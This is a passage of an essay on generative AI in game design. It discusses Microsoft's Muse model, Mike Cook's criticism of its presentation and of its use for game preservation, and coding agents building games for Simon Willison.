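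Cook's remark was right as a description of Muse, but as a general estimate of how far AI was from making complete games, it looked out of date about eighteen months later. Willison thinks October 2026 was a turning point for making games with AI. That month he released Battle Drones, a strategy game in the style of Command & Conquer, and then had Claude Opus 5.5 add a four-player online map from a single paragraph of instructions. *This game was made with AI in 30 minutes* (Dean, 2026) reported an experiment by Yuji Horii, the creator of the Dragon Quest series. Because Horii is such an experienced designer, the short development time is weak evidence of how much of the design came from the AI.

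An agent also has to judge whether its game is good, and the evidence on this is mixed. Each raccoon in the museum had one boulder-sized eyeball floating over its head. Codex missed this when it looked at screenshots during development, and Willison had to ask about the black spheres. Togelius argued earlier in 2026 that AI models had become good at coding but were still bad at playing video games (Smith, 2026, *NYU Researcher Explains Why AI Models Still Struggle to Play Video Games*). An agent that can't play a game properly will have trouble telling whether a new rule improves it.

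Even so, Willison found that asking Opus 5.5 to make a game fun works "uncomfortably well". The model worked on one such request for just over three hours and produced a spot-the-difference game about trees, which he found quite compelling. He improved Battle Drones largely by telling Claude to make it a lot more fun. This is one developer's opinion of his own projects, but it suggests that the agents can improve a design without a person specifying each change.

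Cook's point about training data still partly applies here, because language models also learn from existing work. Willison's games belong to familiar genres, and he supplied some of the odder ideas himself, such as a Pong-like game in which two phones communicate by chirping. The model may have added the stacking raccoons, since the part of the premise that Willison quotes doesn't mention them.

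Willison also tried Spawn, an online game in which players change the world by talking to an AI character called Savi. *Workshop on Automated Game Design* (2026) describes game design as increasingly "malleable", with players taking part in it themselves, and Spawn is an extreme case. Willison asked for a castle and then a dragon to ride around it. Savi suggested, unprompted, that the dragon could breathe fire. That counts as proposing a mechanic, though a very conventional one for a dragon. Willison had mostly asked these systems to make something fun, not something original, so his experiments don't show whether an agent would come up with something like the ninety-second gun on its own.

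## Game preservation and the way Muse was presented

Cook used his harshest word to describe what Microsoft said about old games. In the launch video, Phil Spencer, then head of Microsoft Gaming, imagined a model that could learn old games from "gameplay data and video" and make them portable to any platform able to run the model (GameFromScratch, *Microsoft MUSE*). He said such models can "learn completely how a game plays" without the original engine or hardware (quoted more fully in GamesRadar+, *Xbox has officially opened the generative AI floodgates*). He was responding to a real problem, since consoles wear out and some games run on nothing else.

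The written version, Xbox's *Empowering Creators and Players With Muse, a Generative AI Model for Gameplay*, was more careful about timing but almost as ambitious. The company was "exploring the potential" for Muse to take games from its back catalogue and "optimize them for any device". Optimising a game normally means adjusting its program to run better, whereas Muse would replace the program with a model that imitates the game's visuals.

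### What the recordings leave out

Cook called Spencer's comments "idiotic". He joked that anything is a preservation tool in a sense, including a crayon picture by a friend's five-year-old son of how he thinks Final Fantasy 8 ends. A drawing might preserve something, but nobody could tell from it alone which parts were right and which the child had made up.

Cook said that despite a decade of progress in AI, there is still no method for measuring exactly what a model has captured and what it has missed. Archivists can easily check a copied file by computing a checksum, a short code derived from the whole file, for both the original and the copy. If the checksums match, the copy is almost certainly complete, including any parts that no player has ever seen.

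Muse has no equivalent, because its consistency scores measure only how closely its footage resembles what people usually did. A tester could check a learned copy for a secret room that players already know about, but not for one that nobody has reported. Cook raised this problem with Eurogamer, saying "Maybe there's secrets no one's ever found" (quoted from Gamernet's copy of the feature).

As an illustration, suppose a game has a hidden room that appears in one session in a million, and a company has 500,000 recorded sessions, about as many as Muse learned from. Each session has a 999,999 in 1,000,000 chance of missing the room. If the sessions are independent, the chance that they all miss it is:

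(1 − 1/1,000,000)^500,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

The recordings would miss the room about 61% of the time, and the company would need about three million sessions to get that below 5%. If the room appeared in one session in 100,000 instead, the chance of missing it in 500,000 sessions would be less than 1%.

Real sessions aren't independent, because once somebody posts a secret online, other players go and look for it. But if a room appears in only one recording, the model may have learned too little about it to reproduce it.

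The company could also use a program to explore every part of the game, as Google did with Doom, but that requires a working copy, and anyone who has one can preserve it instead.

### The people who played it

Cook also argued that even a perfect replica of the original software "is not the be all and end all of game preservation" (quoted in Push Square's *Phil Spencer posits generative AI tech preserving old games*, 2025). He cited a report on archiving digital games by Florence Smith Nicholls, who studies games as an archaeologist would. According to Killscreen's *Mapping the unmappable*, Smith Nicholls spent seven years as a professional archaeologist in London, documenting sites before construction, and then began to ask whether games could be archaeological sites.

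Cook has done some of this work himself. In *The Dark Souls of Archaeology* (2022), Smith Nicholls and Cook surveyed two sites in Elden Ring, a fantasy game that people mostly play alone. Players can leave short messages on the ground, and bloodstains mark where they died. The game's servers pass some of these traces on to strangers. Smith Nicholls mapped one ruin, the Church of Elleh, using the length of the player character's foot as the unit, according to the notes for The Killscreen Podcast.

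An archivist who kept only the program would still have the church but lose the messages. Smith Nicholls therefore wants to record the player, the hardware and the software together, which they call the "assemblage of play". In *Permalife Of The Archive* (2024), they treat this kind of fieldwork as preservation in its own right and describe other examples, including an ethnographic study of the online game Wurm Online.

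This argument also gives Microsoft some support, because if play is worth preserving, so is footage of it, and Microsoft had an enormous amount. Museums already use such material. *The Game Inspector* describes an exhibit in which visitors explore annotated level maps, with video clips of techniques, glitches and secret stages, without playing the games.

A museum can use the Bleeding Edge recordings as they are. Training a model on them makes the result interactive, but it also mixes what players really did with what the model invented. The recordings would be more valuable to an archive than Muse. Cook acknowledged that a generative model "might be a nice curio on the side of a real preservation process".

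### When the original is gone

A learned copy makes most sense when no playable version of the game survives. A publisher might, for example, shut down an online game's servers and lose the code, leaving only players' videos. An unreliable imitation would then be better than nothing, as long as nobody mistook it for the original.

Katja Hofmann's answer on preservation was closer to this than to Spencer's claim. She told Eurogamer that preservation was "something that could be exciting to explore" and that she was certain it wouldn't be the only use. In the same feature, Cook seems to have accepted that a reconstruction can be useful, though he would want the original too.

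Even this case would be difficult in practice, because Muse learned from button presses as well as images. A typical video on the web doesn't record the button presses, so somebody would have to infer them. The games most likely to disappear are also probably obscure ones, which are unlikely to have thousands of hours of footage.

Most unavailable games aren't lost in this way. The Video Game History Foundation and a partner found that 87% of games released before 2010 were no longer on sale, according to the report quoted in MetaFilter's *Imagine if the only way to watch Titanic*. Many of those games still exist on old discs and cartridges, so the obstacle is often commercial or legal. The foundation is also strict about what counts as the same game. It regards the 2016 remake of Yakuza as a separate title from the 2006 original, and would presumably regard an AI imitation as separate too.

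Games can be preserved more directly. Techdirt's *No, Phil Spencer, Having AI Mock Up An Old Game Is Not* (2025) proposed that companies release a game's source code once its main selling period is over. Spencer had earlier called for "legal emulation", as PC Gamer's *Microsoft's head of gaming has hope for future of emulation* reported. An emulator imitates an old machine so that the original program can run on a new one, including even a hidden room that no player ever found.

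A perfect copy of Bleeding Edge is not much use to someone with nobody to play against. A model like Muse might help where an emulator can't, by choosing button presses for the other seven players while the real engine runs the match. That would preserve a little of the play as well as the program, but it is quite different from what Spencer proposed.

By October 2026, AI was helping to move old games to new machines by decompiling them, which means turning their machine code back into source code that people can read and adapt. Stefan L (2026) recalls in *Microsoft announces Xbox Labs to explore gen-AI vibecoded game mashups* that a group of fans spent 21 months decompiling The Legend of Zelda: Ocarina of Time. He considers generative AI "very, very good" at the task and reports a sharp increase in such projects over the past year.

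Spencer retired in February, according to Source Gaming's *On Phil* (2026). Xbox's chief executive, Asha Sharma, has since set up a small team called Xbox Labs to explore these techniques. In her announcement, quoted in Parreno's *XBOX CEO Asha Sharma Announces XBOX LABS* (2026), she wrote of games "rapidly decompiled and rebuilt to run on hardware" they were never meant for. Parreno found her interest notable because other companies would have threatened such projects with legal action.

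This is close to what Spencer wanted, and it avoids the worst problem with his method. The hidden room is in the code even if no player has ever opened the door, so the 61% no longer matters. Decompiling can introduce mistakes, but developers can test the rebuilt program against the original. However, decompiling doesn't save the messages in the church.

### From the *Nature* paper to the launch video

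Cook was also concerned about how Microsoft had presented the research. Kanervisto and colleagues reached fairly narrow conclusions. They identified consistency, persistency and diversity (how much the generated clips vary) through interviews, and showed that a model could have all three abilities "when trained on appropriate datasets", as the paper is quoted on the forum Virtual Pet List.

Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told his followers to "just imagine entire interactive environments like games!", according to PC Gamer's *Xbox announces a generative AI model for gameplay ideation called Muse*. Microsoft's blog post *A new level unlocked* went further, crediting Muse with "a deep understanding of the environment" and describing future AI assistants that could help people redesign a kitchen, a shop or a factory floor.

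The tests in the paper, such as checking that a pasted jump pad stayed on the screen for a second, can't support such strong claims. Heise's *Muse* pointed out that the researchers had not envisaged preservation as a use and had suggested no applications for the general public. Spencer was speculating about later models, since he said "you could imagine", but nobody had demonstrated that these models could learn a game "completely", as he suggested.

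Cook's summary of the paper overcorrects. In his blog post he wrote that it "is not really about 'generating gameplay' or 'ideas'" and described it as a study of how designers think about working with generative AI. That fits the interviews, but Kanervisto and colleagues also trained a large model and spent much of the paper measuring what it generated. They also had ambitions beyond one game, as the summary on Microsoft's page for the paper suggests that models which learn structure from data could have "a much broader range of applications" than earlier creative tools.

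The launch video contained both modest and grand claims, because Hofmann and Dom Matthews, the head of Ninja Theory, appeared in it alongside Spencer. Matthews said his studio, which made Bleeding Edge, would not put AI-generated content in its games, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft is using a long-forgotten Xbox game*. He was interested in faster ways of working. Viewers still reacted badly, and Xbox unlisted the video, Vice's *Microsoft debuts Muse generative AI for gaming* reported.

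Cook told Eurogamer that the researchers "were kind of hung out to dry in some ways". He had a point, since much of the anger was about a use their paper didn't propose.

Microsoft's reason for showing the work to Xbox players is less clear. In February 2025 Muse produced tiny images at ten frames per second, and the public Quake II demo was still two months away. The Eurogamer feature includes the remark that "it does seem to be a shareholders thing". Xbox said that sharing AI products earlier would let players and game creators experiment with them, which would help the company address real problems. These explanations could both be true, since the same announcement can be meant for investors and players.

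Hofmann said her team published early partly because academic researchers usually share their work so that others can use it. Her team released the trained model, sample data and the prototype editing tool along with the paper. She conceded that publishing this early had affected the public conversation.

She gives good reasons for publishing a paper. The paper also helped Muse's critics, since outsiders wouldn't otherwise know how often a pasted jump pad failed to persist. The same reasons are weaker for a launch video, because players can't do much with a research model except judge it as a product.

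Xbox seems to have become warier since then. Stefan L noticed that Sharma's announcement of Xbox Labs never mentioned AI, although AI was doing much of the work she described. The same month, Brandon Stirrup, a business strategist at Xbox, said publicly that the games industry was already using AI. Hales (2026) reports in *We're using AI* that Stirrup claimed he could lose his job for telling a truth "that nobody wants you to know".

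### Whether players want it

Companies have some reason to be nervous. Bloomberg's *AI Mistakes Are Infuriating Gamers as Developers Seek Savings* (2026) described PC gamers as "obstinately hostile" to AI, and the developer of the hit shooter Arc Raiders called the backlash "sensational". But players don't reject every use of AI. Some have used it to put Mario's jumping into Elden Ring and skateboarding into Modern Warfare 2, apparently for fun.

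Sharma has said that Xbox Labs will judge its success by whether more people are playing and creating. That measure would be useful for assessing whatever the team releases, but it can't be used to learn what players would have asked for instead.

Cook thinks players should start with the question he put to them through Eurogamer, "do people want it?", before considering whether generative AI makes games better. He said that nobody has to make games with generative AI, or make games at all, and that players don't have to choose from what companies show them in tech demos.
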